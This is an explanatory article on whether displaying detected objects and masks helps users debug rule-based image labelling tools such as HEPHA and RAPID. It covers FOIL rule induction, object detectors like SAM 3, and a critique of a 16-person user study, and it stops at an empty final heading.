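# Does showing users detected objects and masks help them debug and refine an image classifier's labelling rules?

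## What can a labelling tool show its user, and what can the user repair?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "kitchen", "glaucoma" or "Savannah sparrow". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from many pictures that people have labelled. Those labels are expensive when only a specialist can supply them, as in medicine, so researchers have built tools that take a few labelled examples from an expert and label the remaining pictures automatically. Some of the automatic labels are wrong, so somebody has to find the mistakes and, ideally, stop the tool from repeating them.

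Some labelling tools detect objects in a picture, then apply a readable rule to those objects to choose a label. They can show users the label and outline the objects it was based on. Seeing the outlines should help users catch and fix errors, but this is hard to test because tools that show detected objects usually differ from tools that don't in several other ways.

### Two routes from picture to label

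A conventional network turns pixels into a label through layers of numbers that need not correspond to anything with a name. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a radiologist working with a network that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. She might want to know whether a bone spur affected the grade and what the grade would be without it, but a conventional network doesn't support either query.

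Their alternative splits the model into two functions. The first, *g*, turns the image *x* into values for a list of named concepts, such as "bone spur", and the second, *f*, computes the label *y* from those values alone, so that *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). A user can change a value and see how the label changes. The split made the model less accurate on photographs of 200 bird species, where Koh and colleagues' two-stage versions got between 19.9% and 24.3% of labels wrong, compared with 17.5% for their standard network. On the knee x-rays, the two-stage versions had slightly smaller errors than the standard network.

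For pictures of everyday scenes, an object detector can serve as *g*. It returns a set of detections, which are objects that the model reports in the image, each with a name and a location. The location may be a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the object, or a mask, which is the set of pixels that the model assigns to the object or region. A standard measure of how well two boxes or masks agree is intersection over union (IoU), the area where they overlap divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 to 1. Two equal squares that overlap by half have an IoU of one third, because the overlap is half a square and together they cover one and a half squares.

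Earlier detectors could report only the kinds of object on a fixed list, but more recent ones accept descriptions in words. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a mask for every matching object in the picture. The model scores each candidate by multiplying the estimated probability that the picture contains the named object by the estimated probability that the candidate is an instance of it, given that the picture contains one. A system built on a detector typically keeps only the candidates above some cut-off score, so a cabinet that scores just below the cut-off is missing from the list of detected objects.

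The words used to name objects can also be ambiguous. For example, "mirror" may or may not include the frame. Carion and colleagues collected test annotations from three experts because phrases like this have several reasonable readings. A user who would call a desk a "table" may therefore disagree with a detector that is working as intended.

The second stage consists of predicates and rules. A predicate is a true-or-false statement about an image, such as "contains a table". A labelling rule is a logical combination of predicates that decides whether an image gets a label. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HEPHA*, present a tool of this kind and give a rule for recognising conference rooms:

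conference room ← (table ∧ ¬cabinet) ∨ (person ∧ microphone ∧ the two overlap) ∨ (more than 8 folding chairs)

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A picture gets the label "conference room" if any clause is true, so a picture with a table and no cabinet gets the label through the first clause, whatever else is in the picture.

An intermediate output is what one stage of a system passes to the next. Here, the intermediate outputs are the detections and masks that the rule operates on. Engineers of self-driving cars face the same design choice. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers can inspect each stage of a car with separate modules for perception, planning and control, while a system made entirely of machine-learning models behaves as a black box.

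### Five displays of one wrong label

Suppose a tool with the rule above labels a photograph of a kitchen "conference room". The kitchen has a table. The detector may have missed a cabinet in the photograph, which would make the rule's "no cabinet" condition come out true when it is false. Or there may be no cabinet in the frame, in which case the detector was correct and the rule is too loose, since it accepts kitchens photographed from an angle that leaves out the cabinets. The label is the same in both cases, and so is much of what a tool might show on the screen.

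| Display | If the detector missed a cabinet | If the picture has no cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | "Conference room" | "Conference room" |
| Heatmap | Colour over influential pixels, perhaps the table | Colour over influential pixels, perhaps the table |
| Detections | A box on the table; a visible cabinet with no box | A box on the table; no cabinet to box |
| Rule | The text of the rule | The same text |
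| Detections with the rule | An unboxed cabinet, next to a clause that requires "no cabinet" | Correct boxes, next to a clause that they satisfy |

Users can spot some mistakes, such as a kitchen labelled as a conference room, from the label alone, without any explanation. A lay user would find it much harder to spot a wrong label for glaucoma or for one of two similar sparrows.

A heatmap is a colour overlay that estimates which pixels influenced a classifier's prediction. One popular method, from *Grad-CAM* (2016), uses the "feature maps" in a late layer of the network. Each feature map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the method first calculates how much the label's score would change with a small change in each feature map. It averages those sensitivities over the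 grid to get one weight per map. Then it adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the original picture.

A heatmap shows which part of an image affected the prediction, but not which property of that part mattered. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a red sports car. The user can't tell whether the prediction depended on there being a car, on its being a sports car, or on its being red. In the kitchen example, half of the reason for the label is that a cabinet is absent, and a heatmap can't highlight something that isn't in the image. Heatmaps are also usually used with networks that label images directly, so a study that compares a heatmap with displayed detections will often have changed the model as well as the display.

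Detections name and locate objects, but on their own they leave the user to guess which ones matter. A kitchen might yield boxes for a lamp, a sink, a window and four chairs, none of which appear in the rule. If the rule mentions a cabinet and the detector has missed it, the user has to notice that a box is missing. A list can make such absences easier to see. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, showed people six named features beside each photograph of a bird, in blue if the model had detected the feature and grey if it had not. That works with six features, but a general-purpose detector with a vocabulary of thousands would need some way to choose which absences to list. The natural choice is the objects mentioned in the rule.

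With the rule alone, the user can see that cabinets matter in every picture, but not what the detector reported in this one. When the screen shows both the rule and the detections, the user can work through the label by hand: the table has a box and no cabinet does, so the first clause is true. Only this combined display contains both the detector's error and the reason it affected the label.

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the prediction depended on. If the system displays the same detections it passes to the rule, showing the detections and the rule has an advantage over showing a heatmap, because the system computes the label from them. A heatmap is a separate estimate of what the prediction depended on, and Teso and colleagues list among the main objections to such explanations that they may be unfaithful.

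### Noticing, locating, repairing

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of work on language models, reports that some researchers use "debugging" to mean only finding the causes of errors, while others require fixing them too. The wider sense is the useful one for a labelling tool, where debugging means noticing a wrong label, finding its cause and changing the system so that the error goes away.

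Users must notice a fault before they can repair it, and a display can hinder this as well as help. Neat boxes around real objects may make a wrong label more credible. The main risk at this step is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Checking labels also cannot expose some faults. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, trained a bird classifier on pictures in which every gila woodpecker, and no other bird, appeared with a cactus. The classifier could then label a woodpecker correctly because of the cactus. The 18 machine-learning practitioners who examined it did not consider that correct labels might hide such faults until the researchers nudged them.

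In the kitchen example, finding the cause means deciding whether the detector or the rule is at fault. This matters because the obvious fix for one fault can make the other worse. Labelling tools offer four main kinds of repair.

The simplest repair is to relabel the image. *Rapid Image Labeling via Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes RAPID, a rule-based tool that lets users correct wrong labels and then infers new rules from the enlarged set of examples. This suits a rule that is too loose. But if the detector missed a cabinet, the corrected example is recorded as a kitchen with a table and no cabinet, and the tool will fit its next rule to a false description of the picture.

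A user may instead correct the detection. In an example from Bogani and colleagues, a model gives a bird the wrong species label because it failed to detect the bird's striped chest. The user switches "striped chest" on and the model recomputes the label. With SAM 3, a user can draw a box around a missed object as an example, and the model then searches the rest of the picture for others like it. These corrections fix the current picture but don't retrain the detector, which may well miss the same cabinet in the next photograph. Shaw and colleagues relay a distinction from software engineering between "healing", which puts a running system back into a correct state, and "repair", which changes the code for all future runs. Correcting one detection is healing, unless the tool also uses the correction as training data.

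Editing the rule affects many more pictures. Adding "and no oven" to the first clause would keep out every kitchen in which the detector finds an oven. Teso and colleagues see it as an advantage of rules that one edit affects many pictures and that its consequences are easier to predict than those of adjusting numerical weights. But a bad edit also does damage across the collection. A user who deletes the cabinet condition because the detector missed one cabinet will cause the rule to label many more kitchens as conference rooms.

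The remaining repair, redrawing a region, is mostly used with networks that go straight from pixels to label. The user marks the part of a picture that the network should or should not have used. Teso and colleagues describe a network that labels a husky "wolf" because of the snow behind it. The user marks the snow as irrelevant. In one method, the system then makes several copies of the picture with the marked pixels scrambled, keeps the correct label on all of them, and retrains the network. In a two-stage system, redrawing a mask is closer to correcting a detection, and it changes the label only if the rule depends on something like an object's size or its overlap with another object.

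Success at one of the three steps does not guarantee success at the next. Shaw and colleagues cite a study of programmers by Parnin and Orso, who found that tools which rank suspicious lines of code do not always speed up repairs. Balayn and colleagues gave participants a full point for identifying a fault and a suitable correction, and half a point for identifying only the fault. They also considered it unclear which kinds of explanation help with which steps of finding faults in image classifiers. Readers therefore cannot infer from better final labels that a study's users noticed more errors, or from more noticed errors that the users could fix them.

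A person who moves from an ordinary network to a rule-based tool may gain a view of the detections, a view of the rule and the ability to edit, while also getting a different underlying model. Researchers can separate these effects most cleanly with an ablation, which removes one part of the tool and keeps everything else the same. Bogani and colleagues came close to this design. Some of their participants got no help, some saw only the model's label, some also saw the features it had detected, and some could change those features and see how the label changed. All the participants who got help had the same model, so a better classifier cannot explain a difference between those who saw the features and those who saw only the label.

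## How are detected objects turned into a rule that a user can edit?

RAPID and HEPHA use the same algorithm to write their rules. RAPID (2023) is little more than that algorithm, while HEPHA (2025) adds screens where a user can look through the pictures and edit the rules. In both, the user corrects some labels or rules after each round of automatic labelling, then runs the tool again.

### From a picture to predicates

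The tool first gets a description of each picture from a pretrained vision model. Wang and colleagues built RAPID so that this model is easy to swap. For photographs of people at work and of traffic, they used general object detectors; for glaucoma, a model that outlines structures inside the eye; and for birds, the concept models of Koh and colleagues. HEPHA lets the user choose the model. Zhou and colleagues suggest the original Segment Anything Model, which produces masks, for rules that depend on an object's size. For rules that depend on which objects are in the picture, they suggest Grounding DINO, a detector that takes object names as text.

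RAPID turns this output into five main kinds of predicate. To tell whether a predicate is true of a picture, a user has to check something different for each kind.

| Predicate | Example | What the user would check |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | The picture contains a table | At least one correct box on a table |
| Overlap | A person and a microphone overlap | Where the two boxes or masks meet |
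| Count | There are more than 8 folding chairs | One box per chair, with none missing or doubled |
| Area | The cup-to-disc ratio of an eye is above 0.31 | The outlines of both structures |
| Colour | The bird's crown is yellow | The colour inside the right region |

Checking that an object is present requires only a box, but checking its area requires a mask. Some predicates are also weaker than they sound. For example, a person and a microphone can overlap in a photograph even if the microphone is behind the person at the far end of the room.

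RAPID's rules take the same form as the conference room rule, with predicates joined by "and" into clauses and clauses joined by "or", but some are much easier to read than others. Its glaucoma rule is a single clause that labels an eye as diseased if the cup-to-disc ratio is above 0.31. Its rules for three species of warbler have 29 clauses in total, or nearly ten per species.

Even a short rule can contain odd clauses. RAPID's best rule for "highway" accepts a picture with a fence, or with a truck, or with grass and no mountain, or with no mountain. The grass clause is redundant because the last clause already accepts every picture without a mountain. That last clause makes sense only in a collection like this one, where the other two labels are "mountain road" and "downtown". The rule is easy to read, but a user would need to know the collection to judge whether it is good.

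### How the algorithm writes a rule

The algorithm is FOIL (First-Order Inductive Learner), which Quinlan designed to find a definition that fits a set of examples (*Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, 1990). For the label "conference room", the positive examples are the pictures the user has labelled as conference rooms, and the negative examples are the pictures with other labels. FOIL then runs two loops, one inside the other.

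The inner loop builds one clause. It starts with an empty clause, which every picture satisfies, and adds whichever predicate best separates the positives from the negatives. Pictures that don't satisfy the new predicate drop out. The loop keeps adding predicates until no negatives are left.

The outer loop adds each finished clause to the rule, sets aside the positives that the clause covers, and restarts the inner loop with the remaining positives and all the negatives. It stops when every positive is covered.

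To choose a predicate, FOIL calculates a gain for each candidate. Vidal, in *Foil-Gain*, gives the standard formula:

gain = *t* × (log₂(*p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *n*₁)) − log₂(*p*₀ / (*p*₀ + *n*₀)))

Here *p*₀ and *n*₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives that satisfy the clause before adding the new predicate, and *p*₁ and *n*₁ are the numbers that satisfy it afterwards. The factor *t* is the number of original positives that still satisfy the clause. For simple statements about a whole picture, *t* equals *p*₁, and teaching slides from UT Austin use this simpler version.

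Quinlan explains the formula in terms of information. If a third of the remaining pictures are conference rooms, it takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, to signal that a given picture is one of them, and if all of them are, it takes none. The bracket is how much the new predicate reduces the number of bits needed for each positive it keeps, and *t* is the number of those positives. A predicate therefore scores well if it removes many negatives while keeping most of the positives.

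Suppose a user has labelled 4 pictures of conference rooms and 8 other pictures. The detector reports a table in all 4 conference rooms and in 2 of the others, both kitchens. It reports a person in 3 conference rooms and 3 of the others.

| Candidate | Conference rooms kept | Others kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a table | 4 | 2 | 4 × (log₂(4/6) − log₂(4/12)) = 4.0 |
| Has a person | 3 | 3 | 3 × (log₂(3/6) − log₂(4/12)) ≈ 1.75 |

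FOIL chooses "table". Two kitchens still satisfy the clause, so the inner loop runs again. The detector finds a cabinet in both kitchens and in none of the conference rooms, so adding "no cabinet" keeps 4 positives and 0 negatives. Its gain is 4 × (log₂(4/4) − log₂(4/6)), or about 2.34. The inner loop stops because no negatives are left, and the finished clause is "table and no cabinet". The clause covers all four conference rooms, so the outer loop stops too.

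If the user then labels a fifth conference room, where the detector reports a person and a microphone but no table, the existing clause doesn't cover it. The outer loop must run again and add an alternative, perhaps one about microphones.

This rule includes the cabinet because of two kitchens. If both also contained an oven, and none of the conference rooms did, "no oven" would have had the same gain, and the formula could not have distinguished the two conditions. The main argument for letting people edit the rule is that a person knows kitchens have ovens even when the cabinets are out of the frame, and twelve pictures may not show this.

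FOIL, as RAPID uses it, also requires a rule to accept every positive example and reject every negative one. Wang and colleagues warn that one wrongly labelled picture can therefore produce a rule that makes no sense to users.

### What HEPHA's user sees and does

A HEPHA user first chooses a vision model and loads the pictures with that model's output. The user also uploads a small set of labelled pictures, for example ten per label, which HEPHA sets aside to measure accuracy. After labelling a few other pictures by hand, the user presses "Auto Label". FOIL takes about 45 seconds to produce the rules, and HEPHA then applies them to the collection.

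The user can browse the results in a gallery, where a tag on each picture shows whether it was labelled by a person, labelled by a rule, or not yet labelled. Opening a picture shows the detected objects with boxes or masks drawn over them. Zhou and colleagues place this step "in each iteration, before optimizing the rules". In the first cycle no rule exists yet, so the boxes can only help the user choose a label or think of a rule. From the second cycle on, the user can compare them with a rule and the label it produced.

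But HEPHA leaves users to compare the detections with the rule themselves. Zhou and colleagues list as future work a feature that would explain how a rule applies to a particular picture. Without it, somebody who wants to know why a kitchen was labelled as a conference room has to open the picture, look at the boxes, find the rule and work through its clauses. Users can also work from the gallery's overview and the rule editor without opening a picture and seeing its boxes.

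The rule editor shows each rule as a set of coloured blocks, much like the children's programming language Scratch. The user can drag blocks around, add a predicate or a new "or" clause, and change the object in a predicate by picking another from a menu. There are three further operations that affect what FOIL does in the next cycle:

- Removing a clause deletes it for now, but FOIL may bring it back.
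- Locking a clause keeps it in every later version of the rule.
- Banning a clause keeps it out of every later version.

RAPID's version of FOIL already accepted a list of clauses to include and a list to exclude, and the lock and ban buttons let users fill in those lists. Someone who removes "table and no cabinet" without banning it or changing any labels may well get it back in the next cycle, since the same twelve examples give the same gains. A user who adds "no oven" to the clause and locks it will keep the improved version.

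The operations don't include a way to correct a detection. If the detector misses a cabinet, a HEPHA user can relabel the picture or change the rule, but can't draw in the missing box.

HEPHA also gives users plenty of guidance that doesn't involve boxes. One panel shows how accurate each label's rule is on pictures that HEPHA has set aside. A "Preview" button applies an edited rule to the whole collection and recalculates the accuracy. In an invented example from Zhou and colleagues, an ecologist sorting photographs of forests adds "has water pool" and "has crabs" to the rule for mangroves because he knows that mangroves have both. He then adjusts some other rules, presses "Preview" and sees the accuracy rise from 47% to 74%.

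A user can improve a rule by trial and error, keeping whatever changes raise the accuracy, without finding out why a particular picture had the wrong label. With ten pictures per label, a single picture changes the accuracy for that label by ten percentage points. If a user keeps adjusting a rule until all ten are labelled correctly, the measured accuracy will be too optimistic for the rest of the collection.

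### Choosing an object and choosing a picture

A detector may report hundreds of kinds of object in a collection, and the editor's menu has to list them in some order. HEPHA borrows a formula from text search called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives a high score to words that are frequent in some documents and absent from many others. HEPHA treats each picture as a document and each detected object as a word. The score for an object *x* is

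importance(*x*) = (average number of *x* per picture) × log(*N* / *N*ₓ)

where *N* is the number of pictures and *N*ₓ is the number that contain at least one *x*. If every picture contains a chair, then *N*ₓ equals *N*, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the chair scores zero however many chairs there are. That is sensible as far as presence goes, since "has a chair" would be true of every picture and couldn't separate any label from another. The number of chairs might still separate them, though. Conference rooms usually have more chairs than bedrooms do, and this ranking would put "chair" at the bottom of the menu anyway.

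HEPHA calculates the scores when the user uploads the pictures, so the scores don't depend on labels. With natural logarithms, an object that appears at most once per picture gets its highest possible score, about 0.37, when it is in roughly 37% of the pictures. If three labels are equally common, an object found in all the kitchens and nowhere else would score very close to that. But so would an object found in a third of the kitchens, a third of the bedrooms and a third of the conference rooms, which is useless for telling them apart. A microphone that appears once in each of ten conference room pictures, in a collection of 300, scores only about 0.11, even though it may be an excellent clue. The menu helps users avoid objects that are everywhere, but to choose among the rest they still need to look at pictures or know the subject.

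HEPHA also suggests which pictures to label next, a technique known as active learning. Most active learning methods choose pictures about which a model is unsure. Rules give no probabilities, so RAPID and HEPHA instead give high scores to pictures that satisfy conflicting rules, such as those for "conference room" and "bedroom". RAPID breaks ties by how much of the remaining rules each picture satisfies. The tool then groups the highest-scoring pictures by similar objects and suggests one from the middle of each group, so that the user doesn't get several nearly identical pictures.

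In Wang and colleagues' traffic task, 77% of the pictures that RAPID suggested were wrongly labelled at the time, compared with 42% of pictures picked at random. These suggestions should make wrong labels much easier to notice, even if the user sees no detections. An experiment on whether boxes help people notice errors would therefore have to give the suggestions both to people who see boxes and to people who don't, or to neither group.

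### What RAPID's accuracy figures measure

In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported that RAPID reached accuracies of 83.33% to 88.33% on four tasks, using 12 to 39 labelled pictures. Compared with neural networks that they fine-tuned on 60 to 90 labelled pictures, RAPID did better on the specialist tasks and worse on the everyday ones, for which the networks' earlier training had included many similar photographs.

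| Task | RAPID | RAPID without rule edits | Best competing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 85.25% | 85.25% | 73.77% |
| Bird species | 86.11% | 66.67% | 74.08% |
| Occupation | 88.33% | 81.67% | 97.78% |
| Traffic scene | 83.33% | 73.81% | 92.86% |

Wang and colleagues used a script in place of human users. They first wrote a set of good rules by hand, using their own knowledge and professional websites. In each cycle, the script corrected any wrong labels among three suggested pictures, then found the first clause that differed from the handwritten rule and replaced it with the handwritten clause.

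RAPID's final rules were therefore partly copies of rules its developers had written. When the script made only these edits and never corrected a label, RAPID reached the same final accuracy on all four tasks. The 19-point difference that editing made for birds is best read as the effect of an expert who always makes the right edit. The script also used no pictures, boxes or masks, so seeing detections can't explain any of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues later tested HEPHA with 16 people.

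### Newer ways to learn a readable rule

RAPID needs a detector that suits the task and someone to choose the predicates in advance. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) replaces both with a vision-language model, a model that can answer questions about pictures in words. The model is given 12 to 20 labelled pictures and proposes relevant objects, properties and actions, such as "cake", "colorful" or "blow". It then describes every picture in that vocabulary. A separate search program spends up to ten seconds combining the words with "and", "or", "not" and comparisons of counts, and keeps the combination that labels the examples most accurately. On one puzzle, it found a program that tests whether the picture contains something round.

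This search scores whole rules, whereas FOIL commits to one predicate at a time and may make a bad early choice. Averaged over five sets of tasks, the method beat asking the same vision-language model directly by between 5.5 and 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The user can also edit the vocabulary from which the rules are built. When Wüst and colleagues inspected some rules for computer-generated scenes, they noticed that the rules included "red" and "gold" because of a coincidence in the examples. They deleted the two words from the vocabulary, and accuracy rose by 13.3%. This shows that the repair works, but because the researchers made it themselves, it is little evidence that an ordinary user would have spotted the problem.

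The method is worse than earlier ones for displaying detections, because the model describes a picture as a list without locations, such as "birthday cake; candles, colorful". A user can compare the list with the picture but can't see boxes around the detected objects.

*COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on ten rules about ordinary photographs, such as "a couch or a chair, and no person". With 24 labelled examples per rule, Wüst and colleagues' rule learner scored 72.3% on a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to pictures that satisfy the rule and pictures that don't. It scored 89.2% when the researchers supplied the true list of objects. Claude Opus 4.7, which saw the examples and labelled the test pictures directly, scored 75.5%, so a general model can do about as well as a rule learner. The rule learner's advantage is that it applies exactly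 the rule it displays, whereas Claude described one of the counting rules only loosely.

Steinmann and colleagues also found that a high overall accuracy can hide a wrong rule. In a larger test with 25,000 training pictures, they measured accuracy separately on near misses, such as a chair with a person in the room. A simple classifier working from an ordinary detector's output scored 88.8% overall but 42.0% on the near misses. It had learned roughly which objects go with which label, but not the exact condition. A kitchen photographed from an angle that hides the cabinets is a near miss for the conference room rule. If none of the ten kitchens that a HEPHA user sets aside is like that, the panel will show a high accuracy and the loose clause will stay in the rule.

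Other recent work changes the form of the rule or how it is found. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026), a vision-language model writes a short Python program that detects the necessary objects and then classifies the picture, and the model repairs any program that misclassifies a training picture. Such programs can express more than HEPHA's blocks, but only a programmer can edit them. In *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025), the user only answers questions about chosen pictures, and the method accounts for the vision model's uncertainty by working with sets of possible answers. RAPID's predicates, by contrast, are either true or false, even when the detector was nearly undecided.

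There is also evidence that modern rule learners can tolerate some noise. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that the rule learner Popper learned simple "exists", "and" and "or" rules perfectly from noisy predicates. The test scenes were computer-generated arrangements of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, which are much less cluttered than a real kitchen.

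### Better detectors for the predicates

HEPHA accepts output from any vision model, so its rules can improve whenever detectors do. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) describes a quick succession of detectors that accept text prompts, starting with Grounding DINO and OWLv2. YOLO-World (2024) was much faster but somewhat less accurate, and YOLOE (2025) added masks, which SAM 3 also produces.

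Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 and older detectors on a large set of phrases, using a score that combines recognising whether an object is present with outlining it correctly. People scored an estimated 72.8 out of 100, SAM 3 scored 54.1, OWLv2 scored 24.6 at best, and a small version of Grounding DINO scored 3.3. The gap between SAM 3 and Grounding DINO was much narrower on COCO, a standard collection of everyday objects, where SAM 3 scored 56.4 for its boxes and the same version of Grounding DINO scored 45.7. In one counting test, SAM 3 counted objects correctly in 93.8% of the pictures, which matters for predicates like "more than 8 folding chairs".

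SAM 3 would also make it practical to let users correct the detected objects, which HEPHA does not allow. When Carion and colleagues simulated such corrections by drawing boxes around objects that the model had missed or wrongly included, three boxes raised its score by 21.6 points.

A noun phrase such as "red apple" covers some colour predicates, but a tool would still have to compute from the boxes or masks whether a person and a microphone overlap. Somebody also has to choose which phrases to try. As *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) points out, each phrase is a separate query, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the list. Carion and colleagues report a time of 30 milliseconds per picture on a powerful graphics chip. At that speed, searching for 200 kinds of object in 300 pictures would take about half an hour.

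That is feasible, but the list is still finite, and an object that isn't on it can't appear in a rule or get a box. A user who sees an oven without a box therefore can't tell from the picture whether the detector missed it or "oven" isn't on the list. If the detector missed it, the user might lower the detector's cut-off score or box the oven as an example. If the word isn't on the list, the user needs to add it.

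## What did the user study of such a tool find?

Zhou and colleagues asked 16 people to label pictures with HEPHA and with two other tools. HEPHA gave the most accurate labels in every task, and 14 of the 16 people found it the most helpful. But the study can't show how much the boxes and masks contributed, because no two tools differed only in whether they displayed them.

### Three tools and four collections

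The participants came from university mailing lists and research groups. Nine had majors in computer science or data science, four in education, two in statistics and one in psychology. None had labelled images before. They took part by video call, sharing their screens and describing what they were doing as they went. After 15 minutes of training on all the tools, each person did three labelling tasks, with collections drawn at random from these four:

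| Collection | Pictures | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 400 | Four similar species of warbler |
| Glaucoma | 305 | Diseased (116 eyes) or normal (189 eyes) |
| Occupations | 300 | Chef, farmer or teacher |
| Indoor scenes | 300 | Conference room, kitchen or bedroom |

Each task lasted up to 20 minutes, and participants could stop early only if their accuracy was above 60%.

One of the three tools was HEPHA itself. Another was HEPHA without rule editing, so participants could only label pictures, though they still got the usual suggestions about which to label next. The third replaced the rules with ResNet18, a fairly small neural network that predicts a label directly from pixels. Participants could give it more labelled pictures and correct its mistakes, but they couldn't see why it had produced a label.

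The three tools gave the user different things to see and do:

| | HEPHA | HEPHA without editing | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Rules over detections | Rules over detections | Neural network |
| Boxes and masks | Yes | Presumably yes | None |
| View of the rule | Yes | Unclear | None |
| Rule editing | Yes | No | No |
| Label correction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The uncertainty about the middle column matters because HEPHA displays its rules in the editor, so removing the editor may also have hidden the rules. Zhou and colleagues say only that this version lacked the editing features, which suggests that users could still open a picture and see its boxes.

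The study was "within-subjects", meaning each participant used all the tools. This normally makes a comparison more precise, because a quick or careful person is quick or careful with every tool. But each task used a different collection of pictures. Someone might have used HEPHA on indoor scenes and ResNet on eyes, so the difference between their two scores reflects the pictures as well as the tools. Zhou and colleagues randomised the order of tools and tasks and gave every collection to the same number of people, which works out at 12 per collection. If they also balanced the tools, about four people used each tool on each collection.

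### Accuracy, time and number of labels

HEPHA averaged 87.43% to 91.42% accuracy, with the lower figures on the specialist collections (birds and glaucoma) and the higher ones on the everyday collections (occupations and indoor scenes). Zhou and colleagues report the other tools' results mainly as gaps. Subtracting the gaps gives these approximate averages:

| Collections | HEPHA | HEPHA without editing | ResNet |
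|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 87% | 78% | 45% |
| Everyday | 91% | 82% | 51% |

The subtraction assumes that the gaps are percentage points, which fits the reported numbers. Over all the tasks, ResNet was 41 below HEPHA and 31.7 below the version without editing. The difference, 9.3, is the average of the two gaps reported between the versions of HEPHA, 9 and 9.6.

ResNet did very badly, averaging about 45% accuracy on the bird and eye collections. Giving every picture the most common label in its collection would average about 43%, with 25% of the birds and 62% of the eyes right.

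HEPHA users took 13 to 17 minutes per task. On the specialist collections, this was 3 to 7 minutes less than with ResNet but 5 to 6 minutes more than with the version of HEPHA without editing. On the everyday collections, it was 5 to 6 minutes less than with ResNet, and times for the two HEPHA versions differed by at most a minute and a half.

The time saved compared with ResNet is largely due to the stopping rule. ResNet users averaged accuracies of 45% and 51%, so many probably never reached 60% and had to use the full 20 minutes. Zhou and colleagues also suggest this explanation. The time difference therefore mostly reflects ResNet's low accuracy, and is weak evidence of how quickly people can work with an unexplained model that performs well.

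People also labelled fewer pictures by hand with HEPHA than with ResNet. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of the collection each participant had labelled when they reached their highest accuracy. On the specialist collections, HEPHA users labelled 13% fewer pictures than ResNet users. Compared with people who couldn't edit the rules, HEPHA users labelled 11% fewer bird pictures but 6% more eye pictures. If those figures are shares of the collection, that is about 44 fewer bird pictures and 18 more eye pictures.

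### What rule editing added

The best-controlled comparison in the study is between the two versions of HEPHA. Both use the same detections and the same rule-learning algorithm, so the gap of about nine points between them can't be due to a better classifier.

Extra time could explain some of the gap. On the specialist collections, people who could edit the rules worked 5 or 6 minutes longer than people who couldn't, perhaps because some of them enjoyed it. Participant P3 called rule editing "fun" and liked playing around with it. People with the editor also labelled more of the eye pictures. Those without it stopped well before the time limit and might have caught up a little if they had continued. But on the everyday collections the times were similar and the gap was 9.6 points, so extra time is unlikely to be the main reason. The bird result also favours editing, since the people who edited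 rules got more accurate labels after labelling fewer pictures.

Wang and colleagues' test of RAPID gives some further support. Editing by a script that copied clauses from the researchers' rules produced an average gain of about nine points across four tasks. It is a little surprising that novices gained as much as a script that always made the right edit. One possible reason is that they already had some relevant knowledge. Zhou and colleagues mention that participants applied "tutorial knowledge" when they edited the rules for birds and eyes. Someone who has just learned which features distinguish two warblers can put those features directly into a rule. Without the editor, they can only label examples and hope that FOIL finds the right features.

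Participants tended to combine the two methods. After the first round of automatic labelling, they edited the rules. When accuracy stopped rising, they locked the clauses they liked and labelled more pictures so that FOIL would generate new ones. P5 thought combining the methods usually gave the best result.

These results don't measure the effect of seeing detections, because people could presumably see them in both versions. The boxes may have made editing more effective, for example by showing users which object names the detector had used. In that case, some of the nine points would be due to the boxes, but only for people who could edit. To find out, researchers would have to test four versions of the tool: one with both boxes and editing, one with only boxes, one with only editing, and one with neither.

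### Why ResNet was so far behind

The comparison with ResNet does change what people can see, since ResNet has no detections to show, but it also changes nearly everything else. HEPHA starts with a different vision model, learns in a different way, and uses its rules to suggest images, which ResNet can't do because it has no rules.

Zhou and colleagues explain the gap in two ways. In their results, they infer that learning rules from visual predicates is an effective way to classify images, because both versions of HEPHA beat ResNet. In their discussion, they emphasize transparency more, and say that HEPHA's displays let people understand and debug the labelling logic.

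The learning method is the better-supported explanation. When Wang and colleagues' script corrected labels without editing any rules, RAPID averaged 76% on glaucoma and birds, close to the roughly 78% that people reached on the specialist collections with HEPHA's editor removed. On occupations, RAPID reached about 82%, the same as people's average on the two everyday collections. These comparisons are rough because the script always had the correct label, RAPID's bird task had three species instead of four, and one of the everyday tasks was different. Still, the same algorithm can reach about the same accuracy when nobody sees any detections, so the gap is no particular reason to think the boxes helped.

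ResNet was also a weak baseline. It averaged about 51% across two tasks, including occupations, while the best network that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned scored about 98% on occupations. The difference may come from the choice of network, the way it was trained or the number of pictures that people could label in 20 minutes. But a model without explanations can do much better than ResNet did here, and a stronger baseline would have narrowed the 41-point gap without any change in what users saw.

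### Could the differences be due to chance?

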